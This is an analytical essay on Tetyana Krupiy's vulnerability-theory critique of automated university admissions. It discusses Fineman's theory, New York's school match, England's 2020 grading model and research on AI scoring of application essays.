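# Tetyana Krupiy's vulnerability analysis of AI decision-making

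## The article and the theory of vulnerability it applies

Vulnerability theory is a legal theory that starts from the dependence of every human being on other people and on institutions. The American legal scholar Martha Albertson Fineman has developed it since 2008 as an alternative to theories of justice that centre on equal treatment. *A vulnerability analysis* (Krupiy, 2020), published in *Computer Law & Security Review*, applied the theory to artificial intelligence. The article is about how fully automated decisions about people, especially university admissions decisions, affect individuals, society and human diversity. Human diversity here means the many ways in which people can define who they and others are.

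Tetyana (Tanya) Krupiy worked at Tilburg University in the Netherlands when the article came out. The author page on EJIL: Talk!, an international law blog, lists Krupiy as a lecturer at Newcastle University with expertise in human rights law, humanitarian law and international criminal law.

Krupiy accepts that human admissions officers may judge applicants poorly. The article opens with a former evaluator at Brown University who had twelve minutes to read each application, including test scores, a transcript, a personal statement and several essays. An officer working at that speed may overlook what held an applicant back, and may also be arbitrary or prejudiced. Technology companies offer AI as a solution, and computer scientists are trying to make the procedure fair. Krupiy objects that this work on fair procedure draws attention away from how the widespread use of such procedures affects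 society.

Krupiy argues that a technology can be assessed only in a particular context, and chooses university admissions because many universities judge applicants' skills and personal qualities on several criteria at once. The study excludes French state universities other than the *grandes écoles*. An algorithm assigns places at those universities by student preference and home district, with a random draw to break ties, so nobody judges merit. Krupiy also leaves out the beneficial uses of AI for lack of space. Because the article covers only harms, it cannot show on its own that an automated process would do worse than an admissions officer with twelve minutes to read an application.

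### What counts as an AI decision-making process

Krupiy's definition runs from the first design choice to the final answer an applicant receives:

1. Computer scientists formulate the problem. This includes choosing the target variable, the quantity that the model will predict, such as a student's examination grade.
2. They collect, clean, label and combine data. The result they are after influences how they label it.
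3. The model finds correlations. In supervised learning the designers supply a criterion and the model sorts people by how likely they are to meet it. In unsupervised learning the model groups people by shared characteristics without such a criterion. Either way a correlation may mean nothing: ice-cream consumption and shark attacks rise together because both go up in warm weather.
4. The model predicts how a new applicant will perform from the results of earlier people whom it treats as similar.
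5. A decision rule turns the prediction into an offer or a refusal. The simplest rule gives the places to those with the highest predicted scores. Others give up some accuracy for the sake of fairness.

The definition excludes any decision that a person makes using a model's output, even if that output is the only basis for the decision. It would not cover a university whose officer signs whatever ranked list the software produces. Krupiy says only that the same concerns may extend to such cases, depending on the system's purpose. This is a large gap, because the officer's signature changes nothing for the applicant.

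Much of what goes wrong in these steps comes from proxies, the measurable stand-ins for things that nobody can measure directly. Krupiy cites a Yale study in which scores on the GRE, an American admission test for graduate programmes, did not accurately predict how lecturers rated psychology students' analytical, creative and practical skills. Past grades can mislead too, because a model given only grades cannot distinguish a student who did badly during an illness and then recovered from any other student who did badly. The choice of variables can also change how one person appears. Krupiy imagines a girl with 80 per cent in mathematics and 50 per cent in English, and then describes the same girl as a pupil in an underfunded district whose overcrowded class lacks English teachers. A human officer who looks only at grades will make the same mistakes, as Krupiy's account of human decision-making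 implies. In Krupiy's view, however, the officer can also consider a description, such as how an applicant behaved in a team, whereas the designer of a model has to find a number for it.

Krupiy has several reasons for writing "process" where most people write "system". AI techniques change quickly, so a definition tied to today's architecture will become outdated. The word "system" also suggests a machine with something like human intelligence, and it directs attention to the finished product. The Canadian government's directive on automated decision-making, for example, defines an automated decision system by its techniques, such as regression and neural nets. Such a definition leaves out the decision about what to predict, which comes before anyone builds the system.

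A designer might define a good candidate as one who excels at playing a musical instrument. Krupiy draws on the sociologist Anna Bull, who found that children from middle-class and upper-class families are more likely to play an instrument, partly because lessons cost money and partly because music teaching follows middle-class habits of interaction. The model might then predict musical excellence perfectly, and an engineer who examined the finished system would find no fault in it, even though the designer's definition had already put poorer children at a disadvantage at step 1. This is a good argument for the wide definition but a weaker one against automation because, as Krupiy notes, human officers at the most highly ranked American universities already select students in much this way.

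### Fineman's theory

Fineman came to the theory through family law. *Vulnerability and Inevitable Inequality* (Fineman, 2017) starts with the American divorce reform of the late twentieth century, which treated husband and wife as equal partners. Wives had often given up earnings to look after children, so equal rules left them poorer. Fineman proposed giving more of the property to the household with the children, but equal-rights feminists and fathers' groups both rejected this as a breach of equality. Fineman concluded that the disadvantage came from the role of caretaker, that men who take on the role also lose money and standing, and that the remedy had to be a change in how families and workplaces operate. Fineman had already argued more generally, in *The Vulnerable Subject* (2008), that legal analysis should concentrate on the institutions through which a society manages the vulnerability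 its members share.

"Vulnerable" has an unusual meaning here. It does not pick out the weak or the disadvantaged. Fineman uses it for the constant susceptibility of every person to change in body and in social position, for better as well as for worse, and objects to talk of "vulnerable populations" because the label stigmatises people and hides what they share with everyone else. People do differ in their resilience, which is the ability to recover from harm and to take up opportunities. Nobody has it from birth. People accumulate it from resources that institutions provide, and Fineman names at least five kinds:

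- physical or material resources, such as housing, food and savings;
- human resources, such as education, training and experience;
- social resources, which come from families, networks and trade unions;
- ecological resources, which depend on a person's natural and built surroundings;
- existential resources, such as religion, culture and art, through which people find meaning.

The institutions that provide these resources work partly in sequence. Poor schooling narrows a person's choice of jobs, which makes it harder to support a family and save for old age, and later institutions often cannot make up for it. Sometimes an institution can offset an earlier disadvantage. Fineman suggests that a good pre-school programme may outweigh poverty as a predictor of later success at school. The theory applies naturally to university admission because admission controls access to a stage in the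 middle of this sequence.

Fineman argues that the state is responsible for how these institutions work because many of them can be legally created only through the state. Emory University's *Concepts for The Vulnerability and the Human Condition Initiative* calls a state responsive when it provides ways to build resilience and adjusts institutions that do not function justly.

Here Fineman departs from formal equality, the principle of treating everyone by the same rule, though Fineman accepts it for voting and equal pay. A test of equality compares particular people at a particular moment and leaves out how they came to be where they are. It can even protect an existing inequality. Fineman's example, which Krupiy repeats, is the United States Supreme Court's 2007 decision against school districts in Seattle that had assigned pupils to improve the racial mix of their schools. Because the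 districts had not shown a history of intentional discrimination, the rule of equal treatment blocked their attempt to reduce segregation. Equality also fits badly where one party must have authority over the other, as with parent and child or employer and employee. The same is true of a selective university and its applicants, since the university has to be able to refuse them.

Krupiy also chose the theory because it does not depend on a distinction between public and private. Parents, private tutors, software designers and state schools all affect an applicant's chances, and Krupiy thinks it is artificial to judge some of them by justice and the rest only by fairness.

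### The process as an institution

Krupiy argues chiefly that an AI decision-making process is itself an institution in Fineman's sense. She builds on Marlies van Eck's study of Dutch public bodies that use computer programs to combine data from several government databases and decide automatically whether a person is entitled to a payment. Those programs follow fixed rules and do not learn from data, but van Eck concluded that they still change the relation between citizens and the administration, and the relations among the public bodies. Krupiy extends this finding to AI.

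An automated admissions process mediates between applicants and the university by determining which combinations of characteristics earn a place and which qualities applicants can communicate. It also relates applicants to one another, because the designer's choice and weighting of variables determine which applicants count as similar. Krupiy makes a comparable argument about the algorithm that assigns New York pupils to high schools. The admissions process also changes the relationship between citizens and the state. Most rejected applicants will not understand how the choice of target variable affected them, so Krupiy expects them to blame themselves and put less pressure on the government to correct the inequalities behind the result.

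Krupiy does not define an institution, and the argument that the decision-making process is one rests on what the process does. A sceptic could reply that the university is the institution and the process only its tool, much like a written entrance examination, which also fixes what counts as merit. For a single university the reply seems right, and the label matters little. The claim is stronger for what Krupiy calls cumulative use, where similar processes decide on university places, jobs and loans, and people begin to arrange their lives to suit them. The label also has a legal purpose. If the process is an institution, Fineman's theory makes the state responsible for its design, and the state cannot treat it as a private purchase of software.

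The claim raises questions that tests for bias usually leave out. An auditor testing for bias usually takes the target variable as given and compares the model's errors or selections across groups. A model that predicted musical excellence equally well for rich and poor children could pass a comparison of errors. Krupiy would also ask why the university wanted musicians, who could afford the lessons, and what the rejected applicants lose. The audit is still necessary because these questions would not reveal that a model makes more mistakes about one ethnic group than about another. Fineman's *Vulnerability and Social Justice* (2019) similarly describes the theory as a supplement to antidiscrimination law.

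### Objections to the theory

The American legal scholar Nina Kohn made the most direct criticism of the theory in *Vulnerability Theory and the Role of Government* (2014). Kohn examined how the theory deals with old age and found that it has limited value as a guide to policy, does not indicate how to allocate resources among vulnerable individuals, and in its current form tends to promote unduly paternalistic policies. Kohn wanted to repair the theory and thought that vulnerability could still be a useful basis for social policy. Krupiy takes a definition of the theory from Kohn's article but does not answer its criticisms.

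The problem of allocation is acute in admissions. If a university has one place left and two applicants, one poor and the other chronically ill, knowing that both are vulnerable does not help it choose between them. Fineman comes close to conceding this in later papers. In 2017 Fineman wrote that the call for a responsive state does not dictate the form its responses should take, and presented this as an advantage because countries with different legal systems can find their own solutions. That is a reasonable defence of a general theory, but it is a difficulty for Krupiy, who concludes by demanding a legal duty to have human decision-makers. A state could respond to the same vulnerability by funding poor schools better, regulating the choice of target variables or drawing lots. Krupiy's conclusion needs a further premise, which Fineman's theory does not supply, about what AI cannot perceive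 in a person.

*Age, Equality, and Vulnerability*, a law article sympathetic to the theory, proposes replacing equality with sufficiency, which would narrow the gap. The test would be whether each person has enough throughout life, meaning the capability to be resilient. People below that threshold would get priority. This helps less with selective universities, which cannot admit everyone. There, the test would be whether those who are turned away have other routes to a decent education and career.

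Fineman is less conciliatory on paternalism, and argues that existing law places too much value on individual liberty and choice and ignores human dependency. The idea of resilience provides a milder answer, since people who know they can recover from failure are freer to take risks. Neither answer fully resolves Kohn's worry in Krupiy's case, because an applicant who expects prejudice from an interviewer might prefer a machine, and a law that required a human decision would take that option away.

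Five years after Krupiy's article, Teo (2025) applied Fineman's theory to AI much more broadly in the same journal. *Artificial intelligence, human vulnerability and multi-level resilience* argues that existing law, including the European Union's AI Act, covers vulnerabilities that legislators can identify in advance and depends on injured people recognising the harm they have suffered. Predictive systems and content from general-purpose models can create vulnerabilities that nobody foresaw. Teo calls the resulting condition "algorithmic vulnerability" and proposes building resilience in individuals, in the design of technology, and through regulation and other social measures. Krupiy's analysis is narrower and more radical. Teo includes design among the remedies, but Krupiy warns against purely technological solutions and wants people to make certain decisions themselves.

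Teo discusses three objections to the universal view of vulnerability, all of which are also relevant to Krupiy's analysis. One is that if everybody is vulnerable and a whole structure causes the harm, nobody can be blamed. Krupiy's wide definition answers this fairly well, because each step it covers involves a choice that somebody made. But the article assigns most of these choices to computer scientists and says little about the university that commissions their work and could tell them what to look for.

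Another objection is technological determinism, the belief that a technology shapes society whatever people do with it. Krupiy rejects that belief and holds that design can produce either solidarity or segregation between groups. Yet Krupiy also argues that representing people in geometric space, as AI decision-making models do, undermines human diversity, and this would be true of any design. The two positions are hard to reconcile unless the damage to diversity is a matter of degree.

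The last objection is that the theory of universal vulnerability gives too little weight to autonomy, which many lawyers regard as central to human dignity. Fineman can accept giving autonomy somewhat less weight, because she has argued for years that law overrates independence. This is harder for Krupiy to accept, because the article defends people's power to define and express their own identity, which is a form of autonomy.

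## School places and grades: who is grouped with whom

Krupiy's first detailed example is the system that assigns pupils to public high schools in New York City. In Krupiy's account, each child lists twelve schools, and an algorithm fills every school with its applicants with the highest grades. Popular schools end up with the pupils with the best grades and other schools with pupils with middle or low grades, so children with high and low grades study in different buildings. Jimmy, a thirteen-year-old, complained after five schools refused him and was told that his grade was 85 and the schools' cut-off was 90.

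The story comes from the economist Alvin Roth, who helped design the system, but Roth (2015) tells it differently. Jimmy wrote to Roth in 2011 after listing only five schools of a possible twelve. The 85 was his mathematics grade, and the 90 was a former administrator's estimate of what those schools would accept. Roth concluded that Jimmy had received bad advice, because almost everyone who lists twelve schools gets a place at one of them.

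### How the match works

New York uses a method called deferred acceptance. A computer applies it to the lists that families submit:

1. Every pupil applies to the first programme on their list.
2. Each programme ranks its applicants by its own criteria, provisionally holds as many as it has seats for, and rejects the rest.
3. The rejected pupils apply to the next programme on their lists. Each programme compares them with the pupils it already holds, keeps those it ranks highest and rejects the others.
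4. This continues until no rejected pupil has a programme left to try. Only then do the provisional places become offers.

Since no place is final until the end, families can safely list schools in their true order of preference. Roth recalls a schools chancellor who was upset because a friend's child had missed a first-choice school while the child's cousin, who had ranked the same school last, got in. The system has to allow this, because if schools favoured pupils who ranked them first, families would have to guess which schools might admit them before naming a favourite.

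None of these steps involves grades, so the computer follows the same steps whether a programme ranks applicants by grade or by random number. If three pupils with averages of 95, 91 and 85 apply for two seats, ranking by grade means the pupil with 85 misses out, while ranking by random number gives all three the same chance. NYC Public Schools' *The Match* explains that most programmes do not see academic records. Others, known as Educational Option programmes, take pupils from high, middle and low grade bands. Krupiy's description therefore fits only the programmes that screen by grades.

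The match also makes no predictions. It has no target variable and is not trained on data about past pupils, so it falls outside Krupiy's definition of an AI decision-making process. It closely resembles the French university algorithm that Krupiy excludes from the study, except that some New York schools give it a ranking of pupils by merit.

The rules have changed since Jimmy applied. According to Zimmer (2026), in *The high school hunt*, families can now list any number of about 700 programmes, and nearly 130 programmes screen pupils by their seventh-grade averages in core subjects. These programmes admit pupils in groups. For entry in 2027, a pupil reaches group 1 with an average of 94.67 or a place in the top 15 per cent of the class. When a programme cannot take a whole group, it selects pupils from that group by random number. Under NYC Public Schools' cut-offs for the previous year,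 an average of 85 put a pupil in group 3, or in group 2 if they ranked high enough at their own school.

### The algorithm or the criteria

Chalkbeat's *How the NYC high school admissions process sorts kids by race, poverty* (2024) tracks offers at the city's 27 most selective screened schools. In 2020, when these schools combined grades, test scores and attendance as they saw fit, Black and Latino pupils received 28 per cent of offers. Just after the pandemic, Mayor Bill de Blasio introduced common grade groups and opened the top one to anyone with an average of 85 or more. By 2022, Black and Latino pupils' share of offers had reached 40 per cent. A new chancellor then raised the threshold, and the share fell to 35 per cent. De Blasio had also taken away the schools' discretion, so the threshold was not the only change, but the method of matching pupils to schools stayed the same throughout.

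The criteria therefore account for much, but not all, of the separation that Krupiy attributes to the algorithm. In *Integrating New York City Schools*, Idoux (2022) used two local reforms and a model of how families choose schools to estimate the sources of segregation in the city's middle schools. Admission criteria accounted for about half, and family preferences and residential patterns for the rest. The William T. Grant Foundation's *Reducing Segregation in New York City* reports that dropping academic screens across the city would reduce segregation only modestly, and that dropping preferences for pupils who live nearby would reduce it more. High schools may differ, but grades probably don't explain all of the segregation there either.

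The record of schools selecting pupils themselves weakens the New York case as an argument against automation. The screened schools that set their own criteria in 2020 admitted fewer Black and Latino pupils than they did later under a uniform rule. At one of them, Millennium Brooklyn, THE CITY (2021) found that Black pupils made up 24 per cent of applicants and less than 10 per cent of those admitted. According to Roth, before the match began in 2003, principals also held back seats and admitted pupils through back channels. Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and Roth report in *The New York City High School Match* that about 3,000 pupils went to schools they had not listed in the match's first year, a tenth of the number the year before.

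The same evidence supports Krupiy's wider definition of the process, because the decision that separates pupils comes before the matching program runs. In New York, politicians make that decision, not computer scientists. Former chancellor Richard Carranza calls such choices "mayoral decisions" in *Mamdani's schools chancellor to announce NYC education plan. Will it satisfy critics?* (Kim, 2026). The current administration expects to publish an education plan with a section on integration within weeks, but has not yet announced what it will do about screening.

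### What Jimmy deserved

Krupiy uses Jimmy mainly to compare two views of justice. One is just desert, the view that people are owed what their performance and effort have earned. On this view, Jimmy has no grounds for complaint if the schools applied the same standard to everyone and other pupils had better grades. Many New York parents reason this way. Gould (2026), in *After being booed at integration forum, NYC chancellor praised by school parent*, reports that supporters of screening say pupils deserve the more rigorous programmes that screened schools offer.

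Krupiy objects that a grade also reflects the resources a pupil has received from others. Some American schools receive a third as much funding as schools in richer districts of the same city, largely because property taxes pay for about half of school budgets. In the United Kingdom, about a quarter of children have had a private tutor, and children from the richest fifth of families are four times as likely to have one. Krupiy concludes that Jimmy's treatment was unjust if the pupils who got the places came from better-funded schools.

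That "if" matters because neither Krupiy nor Roth describes Jimmy's school. The point about property taxes also fits New York badly, since the city runs its public schools as a single system. Tutoring is a better example. Eight specialised high schools admit pupils by one examination, and families can pay for help preparing for it. Kim (2026), in *Pressure grows on Mamdani to reform admissions to NYC specialized high schools*, reports that only 3.5 per cent of roughly 4,000 places at these schools went to Black pupils. State law requires the examination at three of the eight. The examination applies one standard to everyone, as just desert demands, but the result alone cannot show how much of the gap comes from tutoring, earlier schooling or anything else.

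Roth's version of the story offers a better argument for Krupiy than the one about funding. In it, Jimmy failed to get a place because nobody told him how to fill in the form. In Chalkbeat's *Why high school admissions actually doesn’t work for many city students* (2015), a former enrolment official agrees that the matching works well but says that choosing schools takes expertise or a great deal of spare time. Advice on applying is one of the resources that Fineman thinks institutions should provide, and some families have much more of it than others. It is also cheap to provide. New York's application site now shows families their chances of admission, and Idoux and Corradini, in *School Choice Under Uncertainty*, found that families redirected their search towards schools where their chances were better. Some also avoided schools where their chances were poor, so the information may deter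 pupils who would have got in.

Krupiy also objects that just desert does not account for the harm of segregation itself. Separate schools deny some children good teaching, friendships with children from other backgrounds, and the manners and cultural knowledge that employers and universities reward. They also mark some groups as inferior. A fair contest for places would not remove these harms, because the pupils who lost would still suffer them.

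The Supreme Court's 2007 Seattle decision, which Fineman cites against formal equality, concerned a similar system. Seattle pupils ranked the high schools they wanted, and when a school had too many applicants, the district used race as one of its tiebreakers. The Court objected to the racial tiebreaker but not to the ranking. Fineman's criticism is fair, but the decision did not rule out other criteria. New York now reserves places at many screened schools for English learners, homeless pupils and pupils from low-income families, without using race.

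### The prediction of deeper segregation

Krupiy expects the widespread use of AI in selection to deepen segregation outside the classroom too. Once parents know which habits and lifestyles a model associates with success, they may steer their children towards others who have them and away from those who do not. Models can also pick up shared tastes, and Krupiy cites the legal scholar Sandra Wachter's example of a liking for jazz and Caribbean food, which could indicate a person's ethnic group.

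No study cited by Krupiy measures this effect, but there is indirect evidence from New York that families adapt to admission rules. Idoux found that after two districts there reduced academic screening in their middle schools, application patterns changed and added to the integration. At the same time, white and higher-income pupils became 6 to 8 percentage points more likely to leave the public system than to attend the school that had admitted them. Schoolmates also influence later choices. In *Overcoming Racial Gaps in School Preferences*, Idoux and Viola Corradini found that pupils who attended more diverse middle schools later applied to more diverse high schools.

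The prediction is therefore plausible, but the same mechanism can promote integration if the criteria change. The prediction also conflicts with Krupiy's expectation that most rejected applicants will not understand how the model assessed them, because parents cannot choose their children's friends to suit a model they do not understand. Perhaps only families with good advice could do so, in which case children would be grouped by family income.

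### Young mothers and the weight of disadvantage

Krupiy's example of the young mothers is closer to the kind of AI the article discusses. Mothers who lack support tend to have lower school grades. A model that uses only grades will group many of them with other applicants who have low grades and predict poor results for all of them. The university then rejects them, and without a degree they are less likely to get a good job. Krupiy argues that this process weakens the bond between these mothers and students without caring responsibilities.

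The prediction may be accurate. A mother who had no childcare at school may have none at university and may do badly there. But the model has predicted how she will do without support, and the university could provide that support by opening a nursery. Krupiy objects to treating the lack of support as a fact about the applicant.

One remedy is to give the model a measure of disadvantage. Take an invented rule:

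score = grade + w × barriers

Here "barriers" is the number of recognised disadvantages, and w is the number of points awarded for each one. Applicant A has a grade of 90 and no barriers. Applicant B has a grade of 82 and three barriers.

| w | A's score | B's score | Who leads |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 90 | 82 | A |
| 2 | 90 | 88 | A |
| 3 | 90 | 91 | B |

The order changes when w passes 8/3, or about 2.67, even though neither applicant has changed. No amount of data about them can determine the correct value of w, so someone has to decide how much disadvantage should count.

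Krupiy says that a greater weight on socioeconomic status creates more solidarity between applicants. When w is zero, the rule ranks applicants by grade alone. A positive weight reflects the fact that A's 90 and B's 82 depended partly on other people, and A may lose a place to B because of what B lacked. Krupiy still does not accept such weights as a solution.

One objection draws on intersectionality, the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw's idea that forms of disadvantage such as racism and sexism interact and can do more harm together than the sum of their separate effects. The rule above misses such interactions because it only adds barriers up. A designer can add extra points for particular combinations, and many machine-learning models detect interactions automatically. But ten kinds of barrier produce 1,013 combinations of two or more, most of which will describe very few past applicants.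 Krupiy is wrong if the claim is that mathematics cannot represent interaction, but right that a model will often have too little data to estimate it.

Krupiy's article also argues that disadvantages cannot be compared precisely. The teenagers it imagines include a white girl who looks after a relative and whose schoolmates bully her for being bisexual, and a boy of colour with a chronic illness. There is no common unit for measuring what each has lost.

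Krupiy's last objection is to the use of group categories. Krupiy describes IBM's AI Fairness 360, a free software toolkit, as giving extra points to members of groups that have suffered discrimination. (The toolkit does more than this, with many tests for bias and several ways of reducing it.) To receive the points, a person must belong to a listed group, and Krupiy draws on queer legal theory to argue that such lists preserve the hierarchy they are supposed to correct. People may also have good reasons not to disclose their sexuality or a disability, in which case they don't receive the points.

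Still, crude categories can do a lot of good. In Brooklyn's District 15, middle schools dropped academic screens in 2019 and gave priority for about half their places to pupils who were poor, homeless or learning English. According to the William T. Grant Foundation, pupils then attended schools that were 30 per cent less segregated by income and 13 per cent less by race. In *Ending Affirmative Action Harms Diversity Without Improving Academic Merit* (2024), Jinsook Lee and colleagues deleted race from the data of a model that ranked university applicants for human reviewers. The top of the ranking became less diverse, with no meaningful gain in academic merit. The rankings were also unstable. Under any one policy, at most 9 per cent of applicants were consistently ranked in the top fifth. That instability is a better reason to distrust the model than its use of categories.

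### Whether human assessors escape the problem

An admissions officer with one place to fill also has to compare disadvantages. Suppose the officer prefers B to A, and prefers A to applicant D, who has a grade of 84 and two barriers. The first preference fits the rule only if w is above 2.67, and the second only if w is below 3. The officer has behaved as if each barrier were worth between 2.67 and 3 points, probably without thinking of a number. An officer whose choices fit no value of w may have noticed that one applicant's disadvantages made each other worse, or may simply be inconsistent.

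Krupiy answers that a person can consider a life as a whole and think about how to put an injustice right. That is an advantage if the officer has the information and the time, unlike the hurried evaluator at Brown. Krupiy also mentions a pilot project in which the British university admissions service said that an algorithm had selected the same applicants as its admissions officers. The service did not explain how the algorithm worked, so the result proves little, but it raises the possibility that the officers were using little more than the numbers. The civil society groups whose testimony Krupiy cites object both to computers and to people who tick boxes and work like computers. Their complaint is about assessment by checklist, so a law that put a human in charge of the checklist would not address it.

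### England's grading model of 2020

In August 2020, weeks after Krupiy's article appeared, England graded its school leavers with a statistical model. The government had cancelled that year's A-levels, the exams that most university offers depend on, because of the pandemic. Ofqual, the exam regulator, asked teachers to estimate each pupil's grade in each subject and to rank the pupils. For larger classes, the model did not directly use the estimated grades. It took the school's recent results in the subject, adjusted them for how well the 2020 pupils had done in earlier exams, and assigned the resulting grades to pupils in the order their teachers had ranked them.

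If a school's adjusted record allowed two A grades in a class of twenty, the pupil the teacher ranked third got a B, however good that pupil's work was. The model lowered 39.1 per cent of the teachers' grades, mostly by one grade. Strong pupils at schools with weak past results could lose the most. Pupils in classes of five or fewer kept their teachers' grades because the statistics were unreliable for so few pupils, and this helped private schools, which teach more small classes. The share of A and A* grades rose by 4.7 percentage points at private schools and by 0.3 points at sixth-form and further education colleges. After protests, the government withdrew the model on 17 August, four days after pupils received their results, and let each pupil keep the higher of the teacher's grade and the model's.

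The model used no machine learning and relied on human rankings, but it fits Krupiy's account of grouping much better than the New York match does, because a pupil's grade depended on how earlier pupils at the same school had performed. The harm again followed from an aim officials had chosen, to keep national results close to those of previous years. Relying on teachers also caused problems. The share of A and A* grades rose from about a quarter of entries in 2019 to well over a third, and some universities had more qualified applicants than places.

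## Essays and predicted performance: what is lost when people become data

Unlike grades, an essay has to be converted into numbers before a program can score it, and Krupiy argues that this conversion loses much about the applicant. Krupiy calls this loss erasure. The term covers whatever in a person's life or expression a model cannot represent, and Krupiy thinks erasure affects everybody, including people whom the technology otherwise handles well.

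As a test case, Krupiy imagines a program scoring the lyrics of Queen's "I Want to Break Free", sung by Freddie Mercury, as if they were an admissions essay. Krupiy interprets them as being about a man in love for the first time who decides to begin a relationship with another man although society condemns it. To understand this, a reader needs to know how society has stigmatised homosexuality and have enough empathy to recognise the singer's anguish and resentment. Such a reader would learn that the writer is creative and could argue for a more inclusive society. Krupiy concludes that a program would detect none of this.

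However, Queen's bassist, John Deacon, wrote the song, not Mercury. Krupiy treats the words as Mercury's account of his own life, so the example also shows that a sympathetic human reader can be wrong about an author. The example is still a reasonable test of whether a program can connect a text with its social background.

### From fixed vectors to words in context

Krupiy's technical objection concerns word embeddings, a common way of representing words as numbers in the 2010s. They worked roughly like this:

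1. A program went through a very large body of text and recorded which words appeared near one another.
2. It gave each word one list of numbers, or vector, and adjusted the vectors until words with similar surroundings had similar vectors.
3. To compare two words with vectors u and v, it calculated the cosine of the angle between them: similarity = (u · v) / (|u| |v|). The result is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.
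4. To compare whole texts, the simplest systems averaged the vectors of all the words in each.

Step 2 gives a word the same vector in every sentence. In an invented example with two-number vectors, "liberty" is (1, 0), "discount" is (0, 1) and "free" is (1, 1). "Free" then has a similarity of 0.71 to both of the other words, whether it comes from the song or from an advertisement for free delivery. Step 4 also discards word order, so "my brother supported my father" and "my father supported my brother" have identical averages, although they describe different families. Krupiy concluded that such a program could link words to each other but not a text to the society it came from.

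This was a fair criticism of word embeddings, but better models already existed when the article came out. RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, starts with a fixed vector for each word or part of a word and then revises it in a series of layers. Each layer mixes in information from the surrounding words, so "free" ends up with a different vector in each text. With invented final vectors of (0.9, 0.2) in the song and (0.2, 0.9) in the advertisement, the similarities are:

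| Vector for "free" | Similarity to "liberty" | Similarity to "discount" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed, in any text | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| In context, in the song | 0.98 | 0.22 |
| In context, in the advertisement | 0.22 | 0.98 |

Current language models also represent words in context, on a far larger scale. They can interpret the song, describe the singer's feelings and explain why many listeners hear it as being about gay liberation. Krupiy's claim that AI cannot derive meaning from such a text no longer holds. The models do this while representing words as points in geometric space, so that kind of representation does not by itself erase meaning. This weakens the article's broader conclusion that representing people in geometric space undermines human diversity.

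Krupiy allows for this, conceding that the concern may shrink if computer scientists give machines empathy, abstract thought and the ability to link emotions to what a text communicates. She adds that the closer the process comes to human decision-making, the fewer concerns there will be about delegating decisions to it. People disagree about whether language models have empathy, but a model doesn't need to feel anguish to score an essay, only to recognise it. Krupiy then says the real question is whether society wants "synthetic persons" to displace living decision-makers. Someone could object to that displacement however well the machine interpreted essays, but the objection would no longer be about erasure.

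### One template for every applicant

Even a model that interprets an essay well has to give it a score, and it applies the same template to everyone. Lira, Gardner and colleagues (2023) built such a template in *Using artificial intelligence to assess personal qualities in college admissions*. They had 309,594 American college applications from 2008–09, each with an essay of up to 150 words about a job or activity. Research assistants and admissions officers marked 3,131 of the essays for seven qualities, including leadership, perseverance and a wish to help others. The team then trained RoBERTa models to reproduce those marks.

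On average, the models' scores correlated at 0.74 with the research assistants' ratings and 0.62 with the officers'. The officers' ratings of the same essays correlated with one another at only 0.28.

Whether a single consistent model improves on the officers depends on why they disagreed. It does if they were careless or poorly trained. But if they valued different things, an applicant whom one officer overlooked might have impressed another, and a single model takes away that second chance. Lira and colleagues mention both explanations and say their data cannot distinguish between them. Krupiy's worry about a single template is justified only to the extent that the second explanation is right.

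The scores were also poor predictors of who would finish college. When a graduate and a non-graduate were picked at random, the seven scores together ranked the graduate higher about 56 to 58 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Human ratings of the smaller set of essays did no better than the models' scores, so the weakness is that a short essay contains little information about whether its writer will graduate, whoever scores it.

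The models also made strange mistakes. One model gave the sentence "I donated heroin to the children's shelter" a very high score for helping others. Current models easily detect the problem. Lira and colleagues recommended using AI to augment human judgement, not replace it.

Their results on applicants' backgrounds were more encouraging. The scores differed very little by race, sex or parents' education, much less than standardised test scores did, and agreement with human raters was similar across groups. AJ Alvero and colleagues had earlier found that the content and style of application essays correlated more strongly with household income than SAT scores did. Lira and colleagues think the qualities they measured are probably spread more evenly across groups than topics and wording are. If so, the choice of what to score matters a great deal, as Krupiy argues about target variables.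 The study compared English-language learners with other applicants but did not test dialect, so it does not show whether a model would mark down an applicant for writing in a dialect such as African American English.

Newer language models can score an essay from written instructions. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, studied 7,462 applications to an American master's programme in public policy. They had a language model grade the essays from one to five for grammar, style, clarity, response to the question, voice, commitment to public service, and leadership. Five admissions officers rated up to 100 essays each, and the team used those ratings to weight the seven grades. The combined scores correlated at 0.70 with the officers' ratings.

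Every writer gets a mark out of five for voice, although voice is supposed to be what distinguishes one writer from another. The model may detect an unusual voice, but the score can record only how much voice the essay has. A human reader using the same form would have the same problem.

Krupiy also objects that the choices of computer scientists are often hidden. Automation can make criteria more visible, since Lira and colleagues published a definition of each quality, whereas admissions officers often have no common definition of what they want. But when a team derives weights from past ratings, as Isley and colleagues did, the model copies the officers' preferences without anyone having to state or defend them. An applicant would learn little from the seven headings unless the university also published the weights.

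### Universities with AI readers

Some universities now use AI to assess essays. After receiving a record 57,622 first-year applications, Virginia Tech (2025) announced that it would pair human reviewers with an AI-supported model its own researchers developed. The newsletter NextWave AI describes an arrangement in which a model trained on past essays replaces one of the human readers, and another person steps in only if the model's score differs significantly from the remaining reader's.

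The California Institute of Technology used an AI-assisted interview tool called VIVA to help screen roughly 10 per cent of recent applicants, according to an article on Magzter, a digital newsstand. Bloomberg Government's *Colleges Are Letting AI Bots Help Make Decisions on Who to Admit* (2026) reports that admissions departments across the country are turning to AI for help with essays and transcripts.

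Because people remain involved, these uses fall outside Krupiy's definition of an AI decision-making process. They also cast doubt on the article's argument that AI is redundant once a person reads an application carefully. Replacing one of two readers with a model saves half the reading and still leaves a person to notice what the template misses. If that person scores an unusual essay high and the model scores it low, another person reads it. This safeguard would fail if reviewers began to guess the model's score and match it to avoid disagreements.

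### Applicants who write for the machine

The legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt had argued that people adjust their behaviour to how they expect algorithms to work. Krupiy expected applicants facing automated scoring to write whatever would earn a high score, so the university would learn less about what they could contribute.

Many applicants now use AI to write their essays, even when they expect a human to read them. At the master's programme that Isley and colleagues studied, 56 per cent of applicants in 2025 submitted at least one essay that a commercial detector classified as mainly AI-written, although the programme prohibited AI-written essays. The figure was 69 per cent for international applicants and 39 per cent for domestic ones. Average essay quality rose after ChatGPT appeared, mostly in grammar, style and clarity.

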